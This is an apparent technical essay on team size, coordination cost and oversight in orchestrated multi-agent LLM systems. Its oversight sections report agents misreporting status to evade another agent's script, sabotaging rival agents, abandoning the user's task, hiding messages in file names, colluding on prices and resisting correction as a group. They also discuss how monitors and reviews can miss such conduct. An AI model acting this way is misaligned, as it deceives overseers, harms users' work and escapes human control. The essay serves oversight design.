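| Tested | Existing tests and new tests for `reverse` pass. Not tested together with `case_sensitive`. |
| Unmet condition | The function must support both options. |
| Who can resolve it | The worker assigned to the merge |
| Until then | Leave the main version unchanged. |
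| Unexplained | One existing test failed once and passed when repeated. |
| Full record | Location of the log and the code changes |

**The full records should remain retrievable.** The orchestrator needs only this report to plan the merge. If it later needs to find out why the test failed once, software can search the log in a separate call and return only the relevant lines, keeping the rest out of the orchestrator's main context.

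**Joint testing of merged work.** The worker doing the merge needs both task descriptions and both sets of changes, because the code alone may not show which behavior each change was meant to preserve. It combines the changes in a temporary copy and runs both workers' tests there. This would have caught the missing option. ClonAct's second worker avoided the error earlier, after a warning led it to look up the first worker's edits and include both options.

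The joint tests should also use both options at once, which neither worker had reason to do. Suppose the items are "Paris", "paris" and "Rome", with case ignored and the order reversed. The right result is two groups, with Rome first. If the code sorts by original spelling, with capitals before lowercase letters, the reversed order is "paris", "Rome", "Paris". Code that groups only neighboring items would then return three groups, even though each option works on its own.

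## Choosing the number of agents and levels of coordination

One worker was a better choice than two for the two changes to `groupby()`. One worker is also better for many whole projects, so a builder should find out whether a team helps at all before deciding its size.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Claude Research, which uses several agents, scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's internal tests. Claude Research also used 3.75 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work.

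To separate the two effects, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total budget. The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in the four kinds of team described earlier (independent, centralized, peer-to-peer and hybrid). The main runs used three workers. The table shows the average success rates for single agents and centralized teams.

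| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions were easy to divide among workers. One could read news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third could study its operations, and none needed the others' results to begin. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and everyone could already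 see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do.

The budgets may not have been as equal as intended. Single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralized teams, yet the two succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), which is possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the extra tokens explain part of the teams' lead in financial analysis, and with equal budgets the teams would have lost by more elsewhere.

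### Coordination overhead and error amplification

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead in turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task and a centralized team took 27.7, an overhead of 285%. This figure doesn't measure the increase in cost or running time, because turns differ in length and workers take many of theirs at the same time. The success rates published with these figures match an average over only four of the six task sets, so the overhead probably leaves out the two programming sets.

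Their figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for centralized teams, are easier to misread. The first figure cannot mean that independent workers fail 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high.

The paper contains two measures with similar names. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates, it is 1.18 for independent workers and 1.01 for centralized teams. The trace-level measure, which produced 17.2 and 4.4, uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. A mistake that sends three workers down a wrong path can waste a lot of work, but it causes at most one task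 failure.

The trace-level figures are therefore evidence about waste but reveal very little about the quality of results. When the analysis controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own had no significant effect on success. The independent teams were also unusually weak because the software joined their outputs without a vote or a comparison. Checking the outputs of independent workers should lead to less waste than the 17.2 figure suggests.

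An orchestrator seems to catch some kinds of mistakes. Agents working alone forgot something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams.

### The 45% threshold

The paper's best-known rule is that a team is unlikely to help when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same. The threshold is the point where the predicted effect of adding agents turns from positive to negative in a statistical model with 19 terms.

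Kim and colleagues checked the model in two ways. The first accounts for results on the same set of tasks resembling each other, which leaves only six independent groups. The second corrects for testing 19 terms at once, since some would look significant by chance. A p-value below 0.05 counts as passing.

| Term | p, allowing for shared tasks | p, correcting for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent's success rate | 0.004 | 0.018 |
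| Single agent's success rate × number of agents | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Number of tools | 0.172 | below 0.001 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Error amplification × single agent's success rate | 0.030 | above 0.05 |

Only the first term passes both checks. Its coefficient is positive, meaning that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team, as expected. Kim and colleagues treat the first term's passing as confirmation of the threshold, but the threshold depends on the second term, which passes neither check. The finding that teams do worse on tasks with many tools passes only one.

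The threshold also has some direct support. On the two programming sets, it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). Each case is one model on one set of tasks, and a team counts as helping if the best of the four kinds beat the single agent. But someone building a centralized team can't pick the best kind afterwards. In the published results for centralized teams alone, the threshold gives the correct prediction in 12 of the 16 cases. The centralized team did worse than the single agent in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more. In the nine cases where the single agent scored less, the team did better in five, worse in two and the same in two.

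The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding when not to add agents than for deciding when to add them. Even the evidence against adding them is weaker than seven out of seven suggests, because each score comes from only 20 tasks. A single agent could score above 45% by luck, and a team would then appear to do worse. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

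The models also date from 2025. The strongest in the main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Kim and colleagues tried three later models on web research, centralized teams beat single agents by 3, 8 and 14 points. The model that did best alone gained the least, which fits the idea that teams help less when a single agent is already strong. However, the statistical model wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three models, and they were not best for any.

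The rule also assumes a fixed budget. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let spending grow with the team. Four independent agents scored 68% on software faults from the same collection, and eight scored 80%. Extra agents can evidently still help well above the 45% threshold if the budget grows too. The threshold doesn't account for time either, so a team that is no more accurate than one agent may still be worth using if it finishes sooner.

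### How turns grow with team size

Kim and colleagues varied team size in a smaller test with two Gemini models and up to nine agents. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralized teams gained little from adding agents beyond five. Two models are not enough to establish a general optimum, but both results suggest that it is below ten agents.

The paper also gives a formula for the total number of turns T taken by n agents:

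T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted predicts 157 turns for ten agents, 22 times as many as for one. It is unsuitable for planning a centralized team because it was fitted across all the arrangements. With three agents each, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and peer-to-peer teams 26.1, and a curve that depends only on the number of agents cannot match both. Much of its steepness comes from differences in how much agents communicate under each arrangement.

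The paper's comparison of the arrangements shows that the number of messages in a purely centralized team is the number of rounds times the number of workers. Doubling the number of workers therefore doubles the messages if the number of rounds stays the same. If each worker takes three turns per round, the most these tests allowed, and the orchestrator takes one, a round with three workers has 10 turns, and the measured 27.7 turns correspond to 2.77 rounds.

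| Workers | Turns according to the formula | Turns with 2.77 rounds of 3n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 28 |
| 10 | 157 | 86 |
| 100 | about 7,700 | about 830 |

The last column is optimistic if larger teams need more rounds to resolve conflicts. It also leaves out the amount the orchestrator reads, which still grows with the square of the team size in a flat context.

Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens to reason properly. Their budget averaged 4,800 tokens per task, so ten agents would have had 480 tokens each, or about 360 words. Tian and colleagues' flat session used 2.44 million tokens per episode. The limit of three or four agents results from a very small budget and does not apply to projects as large as Tian and colleagues'.

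### Larger teams in newer experiments

Later studies find no single best size either. Qi and colleagues ran up to 128 agents without an orchestrator. The agents published short results to a shared store and searched it, with each search returning only a limited number of messages. In theorem proving, most of the improvement came by 16 agents, and results levelled off just below 60%. Finding contradictory passages in a large collection of software manuals is easier to divide than a proof, because more agents can read more pages. On that task every doubling helped, from 4.1% with one agent to 50.9% with 128.

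What the agents had to read mattered as much as how many there were. In a debate, where every agent reads what all the others wrote, going from two agents to 16 raised token use on web research from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose and then fell.

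Very large teams can help when time is limited. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave teams without an orchestrator six hours to rebuild a document converter from scratch. The share of tests passed rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, but increasing the team to 1,024 agents added only another 4.1 points. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes work in which two models did worse together than one did alone.

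### Why the lowest cost per agent is not the lowest cost

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library catalogue. They kept the task descriptions, roles and model settings the same and recorded the tokens used. Tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents (six for the cinema booking system), then rose.

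It would be easy to conclude that eight agents is the cheapest team. It isn't, because the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. An average falls whenever the newcomer uses less than the current average, even though the newcomer still adds to the bill. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens of shared work whatever the size of the team, 5,000 more for each agent, and 1,000 times the square of the number of agents for coordination. These figures are invented, but they give a curve of the same shape:

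| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 21,000 |
| 16 | 400,000 | 25,000 |

Eight agents have the lowest average and cost 2.4 times as much as one. The client pays the total.

Using more tokens can be worthwhile if the work is better or finished sooner. Wu and colleagues did not measure quality or time at each team size, so their results cannot show whether eight agents were better than four. They did compare a coordinated team of specialists with Claude Code on five applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, and both used about the same number of tokens. The team took 214.5 seconds on average and Claude Code took 159.7, although most of that difference came from one application.

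### When to add a level

If an orchestrator has more workers than it can answer, the builder can put coordinators between it and the workers. If each coordinator has ten subordinates, a thousand workers need 100 coordinators, those 100 need ten above them, and those ten need one at the top. That makes 111 coordinators in three levels.

The number of subordinates per coordinator, known in management as the span of control, determines how tall the structure has to be:

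| Subordinates per coordinator | Coordinators for 1,000 workers | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 251 | 5 |
| 10 | 111 | 3 |
| 20 | 54 | 3 |
| 32 | 33 | 2 |

Assigning more workers to each coordinator reduces the number of coordinators needed, but gives each one more requests to answer. In the earlier queueing example (10 minutes between requests, 30 seconds per answer), a coordinator saturates at 21 workers. Ten workers leave a comfortable margin, 20 leave almost none, and 32 are too many.

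Each extra level of coordination adds a summary. A single orchestrator reads workers' reports directly, but with three levels, two coordinators rewrite each report before the top one reads it. In their example, Anchan and Sen used 2% and 10% as the chance that a rewrite loses something essential. The chance that the essential content survives both rewrites is 96% at the first rate and 81% at the second. Instructions lose details in the same way as they pass down. Keeping the original reports retrievable avoids some of the loss.

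Each level also adds a delay. At 30 seconds per level, a question that only the top coordinator can answer takes 90 seconds to pass through three levels, even with no queues. The top coordinator's limited capacity is a more serious problem. A thousand workers at this pace send about 93 requests a minute, and the top coordinator can answer two, so the levels below it have to settle about 98% of all requests. The 100 workers beneath a middle coordinator send about nine requests a minute, and that coordinator can also answer two, so the first level has to settle nearly 80%.

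A hierarchy therefore works only if most decisions are local, which depends on how the builder groups the workers. If dependencies between workers fell at random, 90% would link workers whose only common coordinator is the one at the top, and fewer than 1% would link workers in the same group of ten. Workers likely to affect each other's output should share a first-level coordinator, even if this makes the groups uneven.

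Limited context space is rarely a good reason to add another level of coordination. *SSR* (2026) measured the prompt for an orchestrator that chose agents from a list. The prompt grew from 771 tokens with ten agents to 63,645 with 1,000, which still fits easily in a current model's context. When software first narrowed the list to at most ten suitable agents, the prompt stayed at 767 tokens regardless of the list's length. This kind of search is simpler than a new layer of coordinators and adds no summaries. The mathematical project with 999 helpers had a single lead, so even a team that large does not necessarily need extra levels.

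Coordinators are also points of failure. Qi and colleagues made each agent miss a fifth of its steps at random. AOrchestra, which sends every result through one coordinator, lost more than half its score because the coordinator missed steps too. In a hierarchy, losing a first-level coordinator cuts off ten workers, but losing a middle one cuts off a hundred. The software should save each coordinator's record outside the model so that a replacement can take over.

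### Working out a team size

Four things limit the number of workers: the number of tasks that can run at once, the number of requests the orchestrator can answer, the size of its context, and the budget. The lowest of these limits sets the maximum number of workers. The following example uses invented figures of the kind a builder could get from a short pilot with three workers.

A company wants to replace the database library in its online shop. The change affects 32 modules, and each takes an agent about 40 minutes. One agent first has to spend 30 minutes defining the interface that all the modules will use, and one has to spend 30 minutes at the end merging and testing everything.

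The company first gives ten sample modules to a single agent, which converts nine correctly. By the 45% rule, a team is unlikely to improve on that. But one agent would need more than 22 hours for the whole job, and the company wants it done in a working day, so it has a good reason to use a team, provided quality doesn't fall.

**Separable tasks.** Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend drawing the dependencies before starting any agents. The builder lists each task's prerequisites and the files it will change, and the coordinator starts a task only when its prerequisites are complete. Here, 24 modules can begin once the interface exists, and the other eight depend on those 24. Six pairs among the 24 change the same files, so each pair should go to one worker.

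That leaves 18 separate pieces of work, 12 of 40 minutes and six of 80. The stage can't end before the longest piece does, so the useful limit is the total work divided by the longest piece, or 960 ÷ 80 = 12 workers, rather than one for each piece. With 12, every worker is busy for exactly 80 minutes, not counting time spent waiting.

This calculation applies to workers that do different things. When several agents attempt the same problem, an extra one helps only if it makes different mistakes from the others. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence.

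**Request handling.** In the pilot, workers run for eight minutes between requests and the orchestrator takes 40 seconds to answer one, so it saturates at 13 workers. The average response would then take more than two minutes, so the company sets a limit of 80 seconds, twice the answering time. With the same random variation as in the earlier queueing example, the average response takes 74 seconds with eight workers and 83 with nine, so the company can use at most eight.

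**Context.** The company has checked the orchestrator's answers on contexts of up to 60,000 tokens and uses that, rather than the size of the model's window, as its limit. With eight workers, each worker's history reaches about 15,000 tokens by the end of the project. The standing instructions take 5,000 tokens and each registry entry takes 150, so a focused context would have room for more than 250 workers. A flat context, at 600 tokens per exchange, would pass the limit after about 50 requests, and the project generates about 160 however many workers share them.

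The company has a budget of $250. Converting the modules costs $128, the orchestrator's answers $24, and the interface and the merge $20, for a total of $172. Each worker also spends $6 on reading to learn how the program is organized. The remaining $78 covers that reading for 13 workers.

| Limit | Workers |
|---|---|
| Separable tasks | 12 |
| Request handling | 8 |
| Context (focused) | more than 250 |
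| Budget | 13 |

The company should start with eight workers. In the first stage, they can share the 18 pieces so that each has 120 minutes of work, and in the second, each takes one of the remaining modules. Including the waiting, the interface and the merge, the job takes about four hours and costs $220, with $30 left over for mistakes. A single agent without an orchestrator would cost about $150.

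Twelve workers, the next size up, would finish roughly 40 minutes sooner but would cost $244 and leave almost nothing for rework. They would also wait about two minutes for each answer during the first stage. If the 40 minutes matter, it would be better to reduce the number of questions workers ask. Written defaults that let them run for 12 minutes between requests would raise the limit set by request handling from eight workers to 11 without changing the orchestrator.

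Using a cheaper model for some of the agents would also save money, but the savings may not justify the drop in performance. In seven centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models, Kim and colleagues found scores 12.6 points lower on average than with the strong model throughout. Another option is to keep the same model and have it think less. Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* suggests the model's low effort setting for well-specified tasks and fast subagents.

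The same guide warns that sessions with Fable 5.2 may start more subagents than a task needs, so the company should write the limit of eight into the orchestrator's instructions and have the software enforce it. The company should also repeat the measurements during the first hour. If answers take 60 seconds instead of 40, the orchestrator saturates at about nine workers, which leaves the team of eight almost no margin.

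## Overseeing workers and the orchestrator

Steering helps a worker make a decision, while oversight checks whether the workers and the orchestrator are acting as they should. Steering can start from a worker's question, but oversight also has to cover what nobody asked about, because a worker can go wrong without asking anything, even when all the team's questions get prompt answers.

### What steering requests leave out

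Suppose one of the eight workers is converting the part of the online shop that issues refunds. The old database library saved every change automatically, but the new one saves only when told to. The worker assumes they behave alike, so it doesn't send a steering request. Its tests pass because they run against a simulated database, and the shop then starts losing refund records. The orchestrator could answer every steering request correctly and still miss this mistake.

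Steering accuracy therefore covers only some of a team's errors. Suppose a worker makes 100 decisions, asks about ten of them and gets 5% of the other 90 wrong, which is 4.5 errors on average. Raising steering accuracy from 60% to 90% would cut the errors on the ten requests from four to one, but the total would fall only from 8.5 to 5.5. Written defaults help keep an orchestrator from saturating, but they also give it fewer occasions to look at a worker's work, because the worker settles more questions alone.

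An orchestrator with a focused context learns about the other workers only from the registry, where an entry such as "running, three of five steps done" may be the worker's own account. A worker can be wrong about its progress or, occasionally, may misreport it on purpose. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, an agent planned to make its Rust program report "typescript" when other software checked on it, so that a rival agent's script would leave the program alone. It is safer for software to fill in the entry from evidence such as which files have changed and whether the last tests passed.

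Some problems don't show up in any single worker's history. Suppose one worker removes the check on discount codes from the shop's checkout page because the server repeats it, and another removes the server's check because the page already has one. Each change looks reasonable in its own history, but the shop now accepts any code. Attackers can also hide harmful work this way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an espionage campaign in which the attackers had a model split the work into harmless-looking parts and hand them to separate agents.

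A flat context would contain both deletions, but the orchestrator may miss them because it is reading to answer a question about something else. Patel scored only answers to steering requests, so his trials do not show which arrangement is better for finding problems.

In another Anthropic experiment, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it knew only from the reports of four scripted scouts. The reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate, so its false reports would eventually contradict honest ones. On the route decisions, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as that rate increased, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The weaker models received the contradictory reports but made poor use of them. Anthropic never told the listener that a source might be unreliable. Adding such a warning to an orchestrator's instructions would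 take one line, but this experiment did not test its effect.

### A checkpoint that can fail

The orchestrator is a natural place for checks because assignments and results pass through it. It can apply a rule such as "no worker may open customer records" to the whole team, and it can hold back a merge until the tests pass. Kim and colleagues found that coordination failures wasted less work in centralized teams than among independent workers, which supports using the orchestrator this way.

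A central agent can also combine facts that a group of equals would fail to share. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator can fill that role only if the workers' reports include the decisive facts, which short summaries often omit.

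The case against relying on the orchestrator is that nobody else is well placed to catch its mistakes. If it tells all eight workers that the new library saves changes automatically, the refund error spreads to every module. The workers may also be too ready to comply. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents in a serious security incident. The user often reads only the orchestrator's final reply, so they may never learn about a problem that the orchestrator misses or leaves out.

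Using the same model for the orchestrator and its workers makes this worse. Reid and colleagues warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. An orchestrator that fails on the same inputs as its workers will tend to approve their mistakes.

I would keep the central checkpoint because it adds little overhead and catches some errors early, but at least one other check should reach a person without passing through the orchestrator.

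### Anthropic's experiments on groups of agents

Only one of the experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* put one agent in charge of the others. In that experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all the agents in a group shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

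The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a speed that didn't suit human players. Naming a leader is evidently not enough to produce good work. The experiment provides less evidence about whether a leader improves coordination, because Anthropic averaged its coordination figures over the three prompts.

An overseer who looks only at the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that get merged, can misjudge how well agents coordinate. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these were merged into the main version, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with much shared work.

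The other experiments had no orchestrator, so they apply only partly to centralized teams. In the most dramatic one, three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, and none knew at first about the others. Over four hours, agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

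A competent orchestrator would not assign three target languages, but one that had lost track of an earlier assignment might. A truce isn't necessarily a good outcome. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. In many other successful episodes, the agents asked a human to intervene, as an overseer should want them to.

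Identical models cause trouble even without a conflict. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. This can also happen under an orchestrator if its workers share a resource. Each worker's log would show only repeated attempts, but counting requests across the team would reveal the flood within seconds.

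### One lead and 999 helpers

The project with 999 helpers, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues published in November 2026, shows how a very large centralized team can be overseen. The task was to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing its proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. According to the theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long.

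All 1,000 agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts. The helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. No researcher directed the agents during the run, but the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

The agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work in a shared database that many agents could write to at once. Each agent worked on the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, on its own branch of a shared repository. A grader checked their submissions to the main version.

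Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment on its own small virtual machine, with no internet access. The agents needed separate machines partly for practical reasons. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted the memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Each sandbox's only connection to the outside was a gateway that passed on calls to the model and requests to the repository and the database.

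Two further controls on the agents' behavior did not depend on a helper asking a question or on the lead noticing a problem. A classifier checked each shell command and file change before it took effect, and an offline monitor reviewed everything the agents did. The classifier can stop a harmful command but has to decide quickly. The monitor can take longer and consider what came before and after an action, but by then the action has happened.

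The team finished in 28.7 hours. The table compares this with the first complete formalization, which Anthropic published in September. The figures marked "about" in the last column follow from the published ratios of one-third and one-seventh.

| | First run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | research model similar to Fable 5.1 | early Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics | general-purpose database |
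| Direction during the run | a researcher | none |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | roughly 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about 1.9 million lines |

The second team had a head start. It received a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions it needed, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. A single lemma can rest on hundreds of others, so those 47 may have saved more work than their small share of the first team's 29,500 intermediate theorems suggests (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). A good list of milestones also saves a lot of planning. The model and the tools had changed as well, so the ninefold reduction in time does not measure the benefit of adding agents.

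A formal proof is also unusually easy to oversee. Lean can reject an invalid step no matter how confident the agent is, and because people supplied the statements, the agents could not pass by proving an easier theorem. Most projects have no grader this reliable; the shop's tests, for example, wrongly accepted the refund module.

### Why the lead could not supervise everyone

If each of the 999 helpers asked one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the lead would need 8.3 hours to answer each hour's questions. Even if it did nothing else, it could answer each helper only once every 8.3 hours, or three or four times over the 28.7-hour run.

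The helpers must therefore have settled most matters alone or through the database, unless the lead answered much faster than this. A lead that has time for only three or four answers per helper has no time to inspect the helpers' work as well. Checking each helper once for 30 seconds would take another 8.3 hours.

The same applies to people. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that on some days he manages tens of thousands of agents at once (Fortune, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he*, 2026). Spending one second on each of 10,000 agents would take 2.8 hours. At this scale, a person can decide what to check and how to respond to warnings, but software has to do most of the monitoring.

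### A checking procedure

Software outside the agents' control should record every model call, command, file change and database entry, with the time and the worker's name. Logging only the messages that pass through the orchestrator can miss coordination elsewhere. In one incident Anderson describes, agents hid messages to one another in file names on a shared system. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings.

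**Reviews should include workers that haven't asked for anything.** Software should pick the steps to review at random, so that neither the workers nor the orchestrator can predict or influence the choice. The reviewer needs the task description, the surrounding steps and any restrictions, because a deleted check may look harmless without them. Random reviews also work well alongside a reviewer that can search the logs freely. When Anthropic had agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, a group of 45 that chose where to look found 266 flaws, while independent agents with assigned locations found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the assigned areas, but it missed nine of the 21 that the assigned agents found.

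**The monitor should be independent of the orchestrator.** It should read the logs directly and report to a person. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) recommends that an agent use a separate verifier to check its work. This is useful, but the agent can pass on its own mistaken assumptions if it decides what the verifier sees. Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

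The benefit of using a different model for the monitor depends on how much its misses overlap with the orchestrator's. Suppose each misses 10% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of problems get past both. If the monitor misses 80% of the problems that the orchestrator misses, 8% get past both, and the second check adds very little.

Having a model check itself takes less compute, however. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The conversation is already in the cache, so this takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Anthropic uses it as one layer among several, which is sensible because the check may share the agent's blind spots.

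**Oversight should include comparing workers with one another.** Ordinary code can add up requests, spending and failed commands across the team, and list workers that changed related parts of a program. A model can then examine the suspicious combinations. Agreement among workers running the same model is weak evidence that they are right, as the 18 identical branch names suggest.

**A person should be able to stop the run.** The stop command must not wait in the orchestrator's queue, the way a user's message can in DACS. Ending the model calls would leave scripts like those in the language-conversion experiment running, so the software should also shut down the workers' machines and revoke their access to shared systems, while preserving the logs. A replacement worker should start from the task description and verified results, not the old transcript, which could lead it into the same behavior.

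The stop mechanism needs to be tested on the whole team. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept human correction can fail to accept it as a group.

People should check more at the start of a project and less as the workers prove reliable. One team at Anthropic first reviewed every decision its agents made and marked those that needed a human. The agents then learned to bring such decisions directly to the team. Anthropic also reports that some teams limit how much work their agents do in a day so that people can keep up with reviewing it.

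### How much random reviews catch

Let s be the share of steps reviewed, v the probability that a reviewer recognizes a bad step, and B the number of bad steps. If the software selects each step independently, then:

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s × v)^B

If a reviewer checks a random 5% of steps and always recognizes a bad one, the chance of catching at least one of 20 bad steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of steps, so reviewing 5% works as well for 1,000 workers as for eight, although it requires more reviews.

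No real reviewer recognizes every mistake. On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of harmless conversations. These figures are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would recognize a worker's mistakes, because they concern misuse by users and measure agreement with another classifier rather than accuracy. The table shows how much recognition matters when there are 20 bad steps.

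| Bad steps recognized when reviewed | 5% of steps reviewed | 14% of steps reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 95% |
| 78% | 55% | 90% |
| 50% | 40% | 77% |

Random reviews are good at finding repeated behavior, but a 5% sample misses a single disastrous act at least 95% of the time. Every action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database, therefore needs a check before it happens.

Whether the software samples workers or steps also matters. If one worker in a team of 1,000 is responsible for all 20 bad steps, reading the full records of 5% of the workers finds that worker only 5% of the time. Sampling 5% of the steps from all workers keeps the probability at 64%.

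The company with eight workers can afford random reviews. Suppose each worker takes 250 steps and each review reads 5,000 tokens. Reviewing 5% of the 2,000 steps costs $4 in input tokens at Fable 5.2's price, and reviewing 14% costs about $11, which fits within the $30 the company has left. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about one to three false alarms.

A team of 1,000 would take 250,000 steps. Reviewing 5% of them would cost $500, which is modest for a project of this size, but would produce about 125 false alarms. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than ten hours. If the whole run contains 20 bad steps and the monitor recognizes 78% of those it reviews, the warnings would include, on average, less than one real problem. A stronger model should therefore reread the flagged steps first, and a person should see only those it cannot clear.

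### How the cost of comparisons grows

Reviewing each worker separately costs twice as much when the team doubles, but the reviews can run in parallel, so they need not take longer. The cost of comparing every worker with every other grows faster, because N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The table assumes that each history has 15,000 tokens, as in the company's project, and that a comparison reads both histories in full at $8 per million tokens.

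| Workers | Cost of individual reviews | Pairs | Cost of comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $0.96 | 28 | $6.72 |
| 100 | $12 | 4,950 | $1,188 |
| 1,000 | $120 | 499,500 | about $120,000 |

If each review takes a minute and 50 can run at once, the software can review 1,000 workers individually in 20 minutes. Comparing every pair of workers would take almost seven days, so a 28.7-hour run would end long before the comparisons did. Pairwise comparison could also miss a problem that shows only when three histories are read together.

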